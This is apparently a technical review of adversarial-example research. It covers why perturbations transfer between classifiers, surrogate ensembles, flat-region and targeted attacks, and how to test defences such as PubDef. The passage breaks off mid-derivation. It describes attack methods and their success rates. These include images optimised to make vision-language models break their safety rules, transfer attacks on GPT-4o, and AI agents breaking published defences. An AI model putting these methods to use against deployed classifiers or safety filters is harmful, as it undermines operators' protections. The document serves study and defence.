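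Suppose a network represents evidence for four classes, A, B, C and D, as directions in a plane, with C opposite A and D opposite B. Each class's score is its own evidence minus the evidence for the opposite class. An input with evidence of 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B gets the label A. If an attacker adds evidence of 0.3 for C, the score for A falls to 0.7 and the label changes to B, although A still has the most evidence. The same attack fools a second network with the same arrangement. But in a network that puts D opposite A and C opposite B, the attack lowers the score for B to 0.5 and increases A's lead.

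Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on a task of this kind, where they could calculate the best attack from the arrangement of the features. Attacks found by projected gradient descent matched it with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Correlations in the data influence which features are near or opposite each other, so networks trained on similar data develop similar arrangements. As the arrangements of different networks became more alike, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98%.

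Those rates come from artificial data. Stevinson and colleagues report that successful attacks on vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and other image collections have the structure the theory predicts. They consider superposition sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found about twice as much interference between features in non-robust models as in robust ones. This fits the explanation, but adversarial training also changes many other things about a network.

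### Why some attacks on vision-language models do not transfer

Attacks often fail to transfer between vision-language models, which take both text and images. Two groups independently found that images optimised to make one such model break its safety rules had little effect on others. To explain this, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on a model's input can transfer, but attacks on its internal representation of the input generally do not, unless the two models' representations line up.

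The proof uses two networks that compute exactly the same function but store their features in differently rotated coordinates. Any change to the input has the same effect on both. When the change is made to the internal representation instead, its effect on the second network equals its effect on the first multiplied by the cosine of the angle between a vector and its rotated copy. For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, this cosine has an average absolute value of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$, or 0.025 for $H = 1000$, and it is negative half the time, which reverses the effect.

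This result is compatible with the superposition account. A rotation leaves the angles between features unchanged, so the interference and the best attack on the input stay the same.

Separately trained networks do not compute exactly the same function, so Gupta and colleagues also tested ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random seed. Changes to the pixels worked almost as well on the other networks as on the original. Changes to the internal layers worked just as well on the original network but rarely worked on the others, except for some success at the first layer. The experiment used larger perturbation budgets than is usual for CIFAR-10.

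In the vision-language models studied, a component called a projector converts the image encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Each model's projector represents images differently, so altering an image affects the language model more like a change to its internals than a change to its input text. Text attacks did transfer among 16 such models, though success on individual targets ranged from 0 to 100%. Transfer seemed stronger between models built on the same language model, while sharing an image encoder made little difference.

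An image is also an input, so from the general rule alone, we would expect image attacks to transfer. The explanation works only if images count as internal changes. The best evidence for treating them that way is that the attacks did transfer when Gupta and colleagues skipped the projector and optimised its output directly against the language model.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations overlap, but they differ in what two models must share and in when transfer should fail.

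| Explanation | Transfer across architectures | Failure of transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on most inputs | A shared vulnerable point exists for any two accurate models | No prediction for a particular attack |
| Close boundaries | Likely if the attack goes well past the first boundary | Likely if the second boundary is far away in that direction |
| Shared fragile patterns | Likely if both architectures learn the same patterns | Likely if they learn different ones |
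| Similar gradients and smoothness | Likely for smooth models with similar gradients | Likely for smooth models with perpendicular gradients |
| Interference between features | Likely if the features have similar arrangements | Likely if the arrangements differ |

The altered 3s and 7s help distinguish the first explanation from the third. Both classifiers were accurate, so they agreed on most images, and they shared a vulnerable point. The tailored attacks still failed to transfer because the classifiers had learned different patterns.

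For real networks, it is harder to tell what makes attacks transfer, because two models often differ in both architecture and training data. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, varied these factors separately. They trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. They then altered 2,000 fake images to fool each detector, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, and tested the altered images on all the other detectors.

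The experiments used two attacks, AutoAttack and CW-EOT. AutoAttack combines several standard methods. CW-EOT looks for a change to the input that still fools the classifier after small random rotations, shifts, rescalings and added noise. The table shows how much the success rate rose, in percentage points, when the classifiers shared one factor, with the other relevant factors held fixed.

| What the two detectors share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
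|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type of architecture (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The CW-EOT results fit the idea that transfer depends on patterns learned from data. The AutoAttack results are hard to explain that way, since sharing an architecture mattered seven times as much as sharing training data. Mamede and colleagues suggest that a shared architecture gives detectors similar boundaries near each image, while shared data gives them similar patterns, and that each attack exploits one of these similarities more than the other. They did not measure gradients or internal representations, so this explanation is a conjecture. They also trained each detector only once, so the effect of the random seed is unknown.

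Altered copies of images made with AutoAttack and CW-EOT fooled the detector they were made for more than 99% of the time, but fooled other detectors only 7.2% and 19.5% of the time on average, respectively. However, copies made for different detectors often fooled the target on different images. For 64.5% of the images that an average target had classified correctly, at least one altered copy fooled it, even counting only copies made for detectors that had a different architecture and had not been trained on all of the target's data. Many of those detectors shared the target's pretraining, which had the largest effect under CW-EOT. An attacker would also have to find out which altered copy works on the target.

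## How much effectiveness does an attacker give up for transferability?

An attacker who uses the best transferable attacks now gives up very little effectiveness against ordinary image classifiers. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared dozens of attacks, most of them tailored to a single network, ResNet-50. The one that transferred best fooled ResNet-50 on 99.8% of images and seven other networks on an average of 96.5%. Older attacks lose most of their effect on unseen networks. Most attacks also fail when the attacker wants a particular wrong label from a network trained to resist attacks.

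### Targets that answer and targets that do not

In the sup-inf problem, the defender chooses a classifier in response to the attack, whereas transfer experiments such as those in *Defense That Attacks* use an existing target that does not change.

For an attack $\varphi$ and a target $h_t$ from the class $\mathcal{H}$,

$$\inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h, \varphi) \le R(h_t, \varphi).$$

The measured success rate is therefore at least as high as the rate the same attack is guaranteed to achieve against a defender who responds to it, and it can be much higher. The sup-inf value can be higher or lower than the measured rate, so the measured rate is not an estimate of it.

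Suppose a photograph has two altered copies within the perturbation budget. Copy A fools the first two of three classifiers, and copy B fools only the third. An attacker who knows which classifier is in use always succeeds. An attacker who always sends A fools a classifier drawn uniformly at random with probability 2/3. But a defender who chooses the classifier in response to the attacker's strategy will use the third, and A will never work. Against such a defender, the highest success rate the attacker can guarantee is 1/2, by tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B. The coin toss also succeeds half the time against the random classifier, compared with 2/3 for always sending A.

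The attacker's knowledge also affects the measured rate. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, found that published transfer attacks inadvertently rely on knowledge of the target's training data and number of classes, which a real attacker may not have.

### Training the attacker against a classifier that answers

The adversarial example game of Bose and colleagues is a direct attempt at the sup-inf problem. The attacker is a neural network $g$, called the generator, which takes an image $x$, its label $y$ and a random number $z$ and produces an altered image within the budget. Its opponent is a representative classifier $f$ from the class that contains the target, such as all networks with the ResNet-18 architecture. They play for

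$$\max_{g} \min_{f} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(g(x,y,z)), y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big].$$

The first term is the classifier's loss on altered images. The second is its loss on unaltered images from a reference set, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the price of moving inputs in the game of Pinot and colleagues.)

Training alternates between the generator and the classifier. The generator learns to fool the current classifier, the classifier learns to label the altered images correctly, and the generator then has to find changes that fool the improved classifier. An attack on a fixed surrogate stops after the first step. The minimax theorem for convex classes implies that the game has an equilibrium, but nobody has proved that this kind of training reaches it with neural networks.

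The term with $\lambda$ restricts how the imagined defender can respond to an attack. In the Gaussian example, a defender who responded to one attack by swapping the labels of two strips lowered the error rate from 0.309 to 0.067. The swap also raises the error rate on unaltered data from 0.159 to about 0.217, so if the score counts errors, it no longer improves the defender's score once $\lambda$ exceeds about 4.2. A real target usually has to work well on ordinary images and has never seen the attack, so it is unlikely to resemble the defender that a generator is trained against when $\lambda = 0$. Bose and colleagues report that a positive $\lambda$ is essential for the most effective attacks in practice.

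The first test used targets with a known architecture, trained on different images from those the attacker had. On MNIST, the generator fooled the targets 89.5% of the time, the same as the best older attack. On CIFAR-10, where the attack could change each pixel value by at most about 8/255, the generator reached 87.0%, compared with 84.0% for the best older attack and 56.8% for a gradient attack with momentum, which carries over part of each step's direction to the next. In an easier test where the attacker had the target's full training data, the momentum attack reached 99.9% and the generator 98.5%. Training the generator against a classifier that adapts to it therefore helped mainly when the surrogate was a less reliable guide to the target.

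The advantage was larger across architectures. A generator trained with a DenseNet-121 produced error rates of 82% to 97% on five architectures, while the best older attack produced 61% to 77%. (The targets' error rates without any attack were between 7% and 13%.)

Another experiment came closer to testing a defender who responds to the attack, because it used networks already trained on attacks made for other networks. On a ResNet-18 trained this way, the momentum attack raised the error rate only from 16.8% on unaltered images to 17.6%, while the generator raised it to 52.2%. On ordinary ResNet-18 networks, the two attacks had produced error rates of 74.6% and 97.1%. The defender had not trained on the generator's own images, and doing so might lower the error rate further. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples tailored to itself, the generator raised the error rate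 only from 12.9% without an attack to 21.6%.

### Averaging over surrogates

Most transfer attacks use surrogates that do not answer. With $K$ surrogates $h_1, \dots, h_K$, the usual aim is to find an altered image $x'$ within the budget that maximises the average loss:

$$\max_{x'} \; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell(h_k(x'), y).$$

*Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares crafting an attack on several surrogate models to ordinary training, with the models in place of training examples. If the surrogates are a representative sample of the networks in use, an attack that works on most of them should work on most of the other networks too.

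Maximising the average success rate is a sensible aim against a target that is unaware of the attack, but not against one that responds to it, because an attack with a high average can still fail completely on a few models. In the example with three classifiers, an attacker with this aim always sends copy A.

Liu and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the attack's average shortfall compared with the best attack on the whole population shrinks in proportion to $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of surrogates. For cross-entropy, the shortfall approaches $D/(2K)$, where $D$ is the number of pixel values. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so with 64 surrogates the formula gives a shortfall of more than 1,000, which is useless as a prediction. The theorem also assumes that the surrogates are drawn independently from the population, but public networks trained on the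 same images are not independent draws. Liu and colleagues use the theorem only to motivate their experiments.

In those experiments, the surrogates' gradients also increasingly cancelled out as the number of surrogates rose towards 30, until their plain average was close to zero and the search stopped making progress. Methods that favour directions on which the surrogates agree avoided this.

### Flat regions and a bound on transfer

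Attackers can also look for a change that would still work if the surrogate were slightly different. Suppose the surrogate mislabels two regions within the allowed distance of a photograph. One is 0.02 wide and has a very high loss, and the other is 0.4 wide and has a slightly lower loss. If the target's loss has the same shape but is displaced by 0.05, a point in the narrow region is no longer mislabelled, but a point in the middle of the wide region still is. Researchers call the wide region flat. An attack can find flat regions by maximising the lowest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the altered image, instead of the loss at the image itself.

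Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, combine flatness and the choice of surrogates in one bound. Let $F_S(x')$ be the probability that an altered image $x'$ fails to fool a network drawn at random from the distribution of surrogates, and $F_T(x')$ the same probability for the distribution of targets. (They call both "adversarial risk", but here a low value is good for the attacker.) Then

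$$F_T(x') = F_S(x') + \big[F_T(x') - F_S(x')\big].$$

The term in square brackets is the transferability gap, which is a different quantity from the gap between the inf-sup and sup-inf values. The simplest version of their bound applies to any $x'$ that fails against at most a share $r$ of surrogates:

$$F_T(x') \le F_S(x') + \sup_{x'' :\, F_S(x'') \le r} \big|F_T(x'') - F_S(x'')\big|.$$

The last term is the discrepancy between surrogates and targets. Suppose $x'$ fails against 5% of surrogates, and the surrogate and target failure rates differ by at most 30 percentage points for every altered image that does at least as well as $x'$ on the surrogates. Then $x'$ fails against at most 35% of targets.

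This follows directly from the definition of the discrepancy. The definition allows surrogates and targets to disagree to any extent about images that do not fool the surrogates, as long as they are similarly vulnerable to the images an attacker might send.

An attacker has only a finite number $K$ of surrogates, so the full bound replaces $F_S(x')$ with the highest failure rate on those surrogates at any point within distance $\rho$ of $x'$. Flatness keeps this rate low. The full bound also has a term for sampling error. With 200 surrogates, colour images of 299 by 299 pixels and $\rho$ equal to the budget, this term is about 15, although a failure rate can never exceed 1. A larger $\rho$ reduces the term, but the attack must then still work under larger displacements.

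The attacker also cannot calculate the discrepancy without knowing the targets, so the bound can guide the design of attacks but is not a usable guarantee. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) likewise observes that transfer attacks come with no guarantee of success. The bound also takes the distribution of targets as given, but a defender who responds to the attack can choose a network that is very unlikely under that distribution.

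### More optimisation steps

Wang and colleagues let each attack change each pixel value by at most 16/255. The table shows success rates for attacks crafted on ResNet-50, with averages over seven unseen, undefended networks.

| Attack | Steps | ResNet-50 | Seven unseen networks | ViT, one of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | 1 | 49.2% | 28.5% | 11.9% |
| Repeated gradient steps | 10 | 99.6% | 19.6% | 7.5% |
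| Repeated steps with momentum | 10 | 99.9% | 34.3% | 14.5% |
| DeCoWA, which warps the image during the search | 10 | 92.6% | 81.8% | 59.8% |
| MEF, which looks for flat regions | 10 | 99.3% | 86.7% | 68.4% |
| OPS, which uses many random transformations | 10 | 99.8% | 96.5% | 90.6% |

Going from one step to ten doubled the plain attack's success on ResNet-50 but reduced its success on the other networks by almost a third. The extra steps fit the attack to details of ResNet-50 that other networks do not share. With momentum, ten steps worked better than one on both ResNet-50 and the other networks.

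The difference between a row's surrogate and target figures only roughly measures how much effectiveness an attack gives up for transferability, because some targets are easier to fool than others. The single-step attack, for example, fooled VGG-16 more often (54.6%) than it fooled the network it was made for. A better measure compares transferred and tailored attacks on the same target. When Wang and colleagues included VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 among the surrogates, an attack fooled each of them on at least 99.5% of images, and attacks made on the vision transformer ViT fooled it on up to 100%. OPS, made on ResNet-50 alone, comes within about 1.5 percentage points of these figures on the three convolutional networks and within 10 on ViT.

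OPS needs extra computation to get its advantage, since each of its steps calculates gradients for many altered copies of the image. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report this computation. They also found that several newer attacks transferred less well than an older one when tested in the same way, so claims of progress based on a paper's own comparisons deserve some caution.

The benefit of flatness also varies between benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues tested MEF with five surrogates and a budget of 4/255. It fooled ordinary convolutional networks 54.6% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the momentum attack. The smaller budget may leave too little room to choose between narrow and wide regions, but the two benchmarks also differ in their surrogates and numbers of steps.

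Zheng and colleagues used only ten steps for the momentum attack because it transfers worse with more. Their own attack, DRAP, kept improving up to 200 steps. It uses a different surrogate at each step, so the extra steps don't keep fitting the same network.

### More surrogates

Adding surrogates usually improves transfer and only slightly reduces success on the original surrogate. Wang and colleagues ran the momentum attack on four convolutional networks together instead of on ResNet-50 alone. Success on ResNet-50 fell from 99.9% to 99.4%, while average success on four unseen vision transformers rose from 22.8% to 54.4%. A method that samples many slightly different versions of its surrogates reached 99.8% on ResNet-50 and 71.0% on the transformers.

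Liu and colleagues increased the number of surrogates from 1 to 64, with a budget of 8/255 and a particular wrong label as the goal. The success rate followed

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log K + C,$$

so each doubling of the number of surrogates added about the same number of percentage points. With only a few surrogates, the results depended heavily on which ones they had picked. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since it would eventually exceed 100%, but it had not broken down at 64.

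The gains extended to targets with defences, even though all the surrogates were ordinary networks. Liu and colleagues report improvements of more than 20% against adversarially trained networks and more than 70% against a defence that removes noise from images. They also succeeded more than 90% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o, using a group of image encoders as surrogates. The attacks that failed to transfer between vision-language models had a different aim, which was to make a model break its safety rules. In Liu and colleagues' tests on open models, the model only had to mention a chosen object when describing the picture.

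An attacker can add surrogates without a proportional increase in computation. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), an attack on four surrogates had an average success rate of 45.2% on eight targets, and took 5.4 minutes and 18.4 GB of memory. A version that used only some of the surrogates at each step reached 44.4% in 3.1 minutes with 11.2 GB.

Transferability depends on the variety of the surrogate models as well as their number. *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023) found that attacks made on four surrogates beat those made on two by around 20% on average, but that attacks made only on convolutional networks transferred poorly to vision transformers. Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of variety by removing one type of network at a time from DRAP's surrogates.

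| Type removed from the surrogates | Success on that type before | Success on that type after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional networks | 80.3% | 47.8% |
| Ordinary transformer-like networks | 42.6% | 35.2% |
| Adversarially trained convolutional networks | 24.9% | 23.7% |
| Adversarially trained transformer-like networks | 20.2% | 16.6% |

Removing half of the networks of one type made little difference, so a few examples of each type may be enough.

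DRAP's results also suggest that the number of surrogates matters more than flatness. Averaged over 31 targets, the plain repeated attack succeeded 22.2% of the time with five surrogates, while DRAP succeeded about 46% of the time with 200 (40 training snapshots from each of five architectures). Without the search for flat regions, DRAP still reached 43.6%, so flatness added only about 2.5 percentage points. The number of surrogates does not explain all of the remaining difference, because the version without flatness also uses momentum, which the plain attack lacks.

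### Asking for a particular wrong label

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one label chosen in advance, so far fewer altered images succeed, and the ones that do may differ between networks. Wang and colleagues tested the same methods as both untargeted and targeted attacks, again with a budget of 16/255 and ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

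| Method | Any wrong label: ResNet-50 | Any wrong label: seven unseen networks | Chosen label: ResNet-50 | Chosen label: seven unseen networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 99.8% | 96.5% | 84.4% | 23.7% |
| BSR | 99.0% | 84.5% | 100.0% | 27.0% |
| DeCoWA | 92.6% | 81.8% | 100.0% | 25.9% |
| L2T | 99.5% | 85.5% | 100.0% | 77.6% |

The targeted attacks used 300 steps instead of 10, which helps explain why DeCoWA did better on ResNet-50 despite the harder goal. On the unseen networks, its success fell by more than two-thirds. L2T, which learns what combination of image transformations to use at each step, lost much less. It also transferred better than the benchmark's attacks designed specifically for chosen labels.

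Plain averaging over surrogates produced the chosen label on 99.7% of images for ResNet-50, but on fewer than 1% for each of the four vision transformers. When the goal was any wrong label, the corresponding figures for the transformers were between 32% and 68%.

Defences make targeted transfer even harder. On the benchmark's adversarially trained network, every targeted attack except OPS had a success rate of 0.3% or less. OPS reached 45.2%, more than twice its rate on the undefended VGG-16, so the result needs checking. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, DRAP produced the chosen label 77.6% of the time on ordinary convolutional networks and 13.4% on adversarially trained ones. For the momentum attack, the rates were 5.3% and 0.0%.

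### When the two aims conflict

Whether an attacker has to choose between success on the surrogate and success on other models depends partly on the budget. In the earlier example, one classifier erred once an input had moved 0.9 to the right and the other once it had moved 0.9 upwards, so an attacker with a budget of 1 could not fool both at once. With a budget of 1.3, a diagonal move fools both, and the attacker no longer gives up any errors for transferability. A budget of 16/255 seems large enough for something similar to happen on ordinary networks. Many altered images fool ResNet-50, and a good method finds one that also fools other networks, which is how momentum, flatness and extra surrogates can improve transfer while success on the surrogate stays above 99%.

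The "no free lunch" result of Pinot and colleagues does not apply to these experiments, because the attacker incurs no penalty for altering an input.

The trade-off between effectiveness and transferability is easier to see with a smaller perturbation budget. Bose and colleagues trained two versions of their generator using a Wide ResNet and a budget of about 8/255. The first version produced an error rate of 98.5% on Wide ResNets but only 40.8% on VGG-16. The second raised the error rate on VGG-16 to 86.2% but lowered it on Wide ResNets to 81.1%.

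Attackers may also have to choose between kinds of target. In *RobustBlack* (2024), ordinary surrogates did better than robust ones by an average of 35 percentage points against an ordinary ResNet-50, but robust surrogates did better by an average of 6 points against robust targets. This seems at odds with the finding in *Defense That Attacks* that attacks made on adversarially trained networks transfer widely. The training budget may explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues found that a little adversarial training improves a surrogate and a lot makes it worse.

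Using both kinds of surrogate does not entirely remove the choice. Zheng and colleagues compared DRAP with SIA, an attack that transforms different parts of the image separately. Both attacks used the same five architectures, two of them adversarially trained, and a budget of 4/255.

| Target | SIA | DRAP | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional networks | 82.9% | 80.3% | 86.9% |
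| Ordinary transformer-like networks | 49.2% | 42.6% | 55.3% |
| Adversarially trained convolutional networks | 17.5% | 24.9% | 25.6% |
| Adversarially trained transformer-like networks | 12.8% | 20.2% | 18.2% |

SIA was better on ordinary targets, and DRAP was better on adversarially trained ones. Combining the two beat SIA on all four types of target and DRAP on three, but was 2 percentage points worse than DRAP on adversarially trained transformer-like networks.

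## How should a defence be tested if the attacker may see it first?

Testing a defence that an attacker may see first requires an attack designed against that defence. Transferred attacks show only how well it resists attackers who can't see it, and the two results can be very different. PubDef, a defence from 2023, classified 88.6% of images correctly under the most successful of 264 transferred attacks but none under a tailored attack.

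### What a test can establish

Researchers usually report a defence's robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly under attack. For a classifier $h$, the true figure is $1 - R_\varepsilon(h)$. An attack may miss some errors within the budget, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. A transferred attack usually gives a looser bound because it was not optimised against $h$. An adaptive attack tries to reach the inner supremum of the inf-sup problem for a fixed $h$, so even a perfect one would not show whether another classifier is more robust.

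An attack can use the target's weights and still miss most of the errors. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. It follows the target's own gradients, but its goal is the same for every defence. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies a type of defence that exploits this. The network has a dummy class for each real class, so a ten-class problem has twenty outputs. It learns to label altered pictures of cats "dummy cat", which the defence then converts back to "cat".

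AutoAttack tries to raise any other output above "cat". The easiest to raise is "dummy cat", which does the defender no harm. Yu and colleagues designed an attack that lowers "cat" and "dummy cat" together, so the image has to end up in a different real class. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the defence's accuracy was 58.61% under AutoAttack and 29.52% under the new attack. For one version of the defence, accuracy was 35.60% when the new attack ran for 100 steps and 26.42% when it ran for 1,000 steps and also aimed at particular wrong labels. A longer or better search might lower it further.

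For the leading networks on RobustBench, the details of the attack seem to matter much less. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ran a reduced AutoAttack, with 40 steps instead of 100, on a quarter of the test images and got accuracies only about half a percentage point above the leaderboard's. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), the network listed fifth for CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of 70.69%, which is also an upper bound.

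### Training against an attack that keeps changing

Adversarial training is a direct attempt at the inf-sup problem, with a training loss in place of errors:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,x') \le \varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y)\Big].$$

At each step, the trainer runs an attack such as projected gradient descent against the network with its current weights $\theta$, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. This changes the network, so the next step needs a new attack. The attacker therefore always responds to the current network, but a short gradient search may not find the maximum loss, and training may not find the best weights.

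Pinot and colleagues also conclude from their Theorem 1 that adversarial training can never produce a perfect defence. They imagine a defender who computes an optimal attack $\varphi$ on a classifier and trains a new classifier $h'$ to resist it. If $h'$ is a best response to $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ can't be a best response to $h'$, because the pair would then be an equilibrium, which the theorem rules out. A better attack on $h'$ must therefore exist, and the same argument applies after every further round of training.

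This reasoning is valid for deterministic classifiers and an attacker who is penalized for altering inputs, which is the setting the theorem covers. But the theorem does not establish how much better the new attack is, and a new attack does not mean that the retraining failed. In an illustration by Pinot and colleagues with a handful of points, retraining prevents five attacks and makes four new ones possible, so the number of successful attacks falls from eight to seven. A defender who has to move first wants the classifier on which the best attack does the least damage. Such a classifier can exist even when there is no equilibrium, and its adversarial risk already accounts for the best attack on it.

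The argument also assumes that the attack stays fixed while the defender retrains completely. The Gaussian example, which has no penalty, shows that retraining against a fixed attack can make a classifier less robust. A defender who retrains against the attack that moves only the inputs it can flip will swap the labels of the two strips next to the boundary, which gives an error rate of 0.067 under that attack. But a new tailored attack can make this classifier wrong on every plus input below 1 and every minus input above −1, which is half of the data. Retraining has therefore raised the adversarial risk from 0.309 to 0.5, while a test that reused the old attack would show a drop to 0.067.

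If the attacker instead shifts every input by the full budget, the defender's best response is to leave the boundary at 0, and the same attack remains optimal. Pinot and colleagues describe this equilibrium, call it trivial and introduce the penalty partly to remove it. Their conclusion therefore does not hold in general for the game without a penalty, which is what robustness tests normally measure. It does not cover mixtures of classifiers either, since Carlier and Sylvestre proved that equilibria can exist for those even with a penalty. In practice, adversarial training recomputes the attack after every small change to the weights, so it need not make the large jump in the Gaussian example. However, nothing guarantees that it converges to the best network.

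### A defence built only against public models

*PUBDEF* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence against an attacker who cannot see the target model. This attacker can download every public model for the same task and tailor attacks to them, but can't train a model or search for an attack by repeatedly querying the target. Each attack therefore combines one public model with one known algorithm, so the attacker has a finite list of options.

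The researchers first tried a small game with four public models and one attack algorithm, projected gradient descent. The defender trained four networks, each on attacks from one of the public models, and could pick one at random. Each network did well against the attack it had trained on and worse against the others. When both players randomized optimally, the average accuracy was 73.0%.

A single network trained on all four attacks in equal shares did much better, with accuracies of 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0%. A random draw among specialists often picks one that was never trained on the attack being used. Von Neumann's theorem no longer applies when the defender can choose any weights, and Sitawarin and colleagues know of no efficient way to compute an equilibrium. They settled for drawing one of the chosen attacks at random at each training step.

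They also had to decide which public models to train against. The way a public model had been trained turned out to matter most, so they took one from each of four groups:

- ordinary networks
- networks adversarially trained with a limit on the change to each pixel
- networks adversarially trained with a limit on straight-line distance
- networks trained to cope with corruptions such as noise and blur.

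Leaving out the third group lowered accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by 28.5 percentage points, and leaving out the fourth lowered it by 31.7. Training on all 24 public models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about one point.

The main test used 11 attack algorithms on each of the 24 public models, for a total of 264 attacks. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and then accuracy under whichever attack worked best. The adversarially trained networks are the most robust ones on RobustBench with the same architecture as PubDef.

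| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 0.0% | 80.4% / 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% / 66.7% | 63.9% / 39.1% | not tested |
| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

PubDef kept nearly all of the undefended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and it was more accurate than the other defences under transferred attacks. It was trained on four of the 264 attacks for CIFAR-10, and the other 260 lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points, from 90.3% to 88.6%. On ImageNet, the unseen attacks lowered it by 7.6 points. But projected gradient descent using PubDef's own weights, with enough steps, reduced its accuracy to 0%.

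The earlier measurements of transfer used targets that had not responded to the attack. In PubDef, the attacks come first and the defender responds, as in the sup-inf problem. The strongest of the 264 attacks made an undefended CIFAR-10 network misclassify every image, but none made PubDef misclassify more than 11.4%. Therefore, no single one of these attacks, or random choice among them, can guarantee an error rate above 11.4% against a defender who is free to respond.

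A better transferable attack may still exist. The test included attacks on groups of four public models, and these did no better than the best attack on a single model. But later work has used 64 or 200 surrogates, and Bose and colleagues train an attacker against a classifier that adapts to it. PubDef's 88.6% was not measured against either kind of attack.

### Will the attacker stay blind?

Sitawarin and colleagues argue that the field has concentrated on an unrealistically strong attacker. An operator can keep a model's weights secret, return only labels, limit the number of queries and watch for suspicious ones. In authentication or malware detection, a single failed attempt may expose the attacker. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 11 to 18 percentage points, a large loss for protection against an attack that may never come. PubDef is also faster to train, because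 its altered images don't depend on the network being trained and the defender makes them only once. Fifty passes through the data take about half as long as with adversarial training.

Secrecy is hardest to maintain when the model runs on users' devices. Sitawarin and colleagues accept that attackers can then recover the weights, and cite a study that did this with Google's filter for phishing pages. How much this matters depends on how likely a leak is. If an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network keeps 50% accuracy once its weights are known, PubDef has higher average accuracy under attack only when the chance that the attacker has the weights is below about 28%. But most inputs in ordinary use are not attacked, and on those PubDef is almost 11 percentage points more accurate.

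An attacker may also be able to query the target model. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attacker could send 1,000 queries per image and see the model's confidence scores. PubDef's accuracy fell to 8.8%, and the adversarially trained network's to 67.3%. When the researchers added random noise to the inputs, a known defence against query attacks, accuracy under attack rose to 79.8% for PubDef and 78.9% for the other network. But the noise also lowered PubDef's accuracy on unaltered images from 96.1% to 88.9%, only about 4 points above the adversarially trained network. An attacker who knew about the noise could also send each altered image several times and average the answers.

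The assumption that the attacker can't train a model seems the weakest to me. Papernot and colleagues needed only 800 queries to train surrogates for Amazon's and Google's classifiers. An attacker with suitable data could also train a copy of PubDef from its published recipe and develop attacks on that copy. Gupta and colleagues found that attacks on pixels worked almost as well on networks that differed from the original only in their random seed, so a copy of PubDef might be a very good surrogate. Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a determined attacker with a private surrogate could get past the defence.

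Their case also assumes that strong attacks require expertise, but AI systems are making that expertise easier to obtain. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the papers and code for image defences and asked for altered images that would defeat them. The benchmark contains 51 working implementations from published research and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. In the conference version, the strongest group of agents broke 37% of the research implementations and 87% of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the research implementations, compared with 13% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones can probably do better.

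A defence that resists only transferred attacks makes most sense for a model behind a tightly controlled interface, where an attacker gets few attempts. The operator still needs to know the white-box result, because it shows how well the defence would hold up if the model leaked.

### A payoff table of attacks and defences

A defender with several defences and several known attacks can test every attack against every defence and calculate how often to use each defence. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) does this with seven defences on CIFAR-10. The attacker knows all seven and their weights, but not which one the defender will draw.

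Let $A_{d,a}$ be the accuracy of defence $d$ under attack $a$, and let $q_d$ be the probability of using that defence. The defender looks for the probabilities that guarantee the highest average accuracy $v$:

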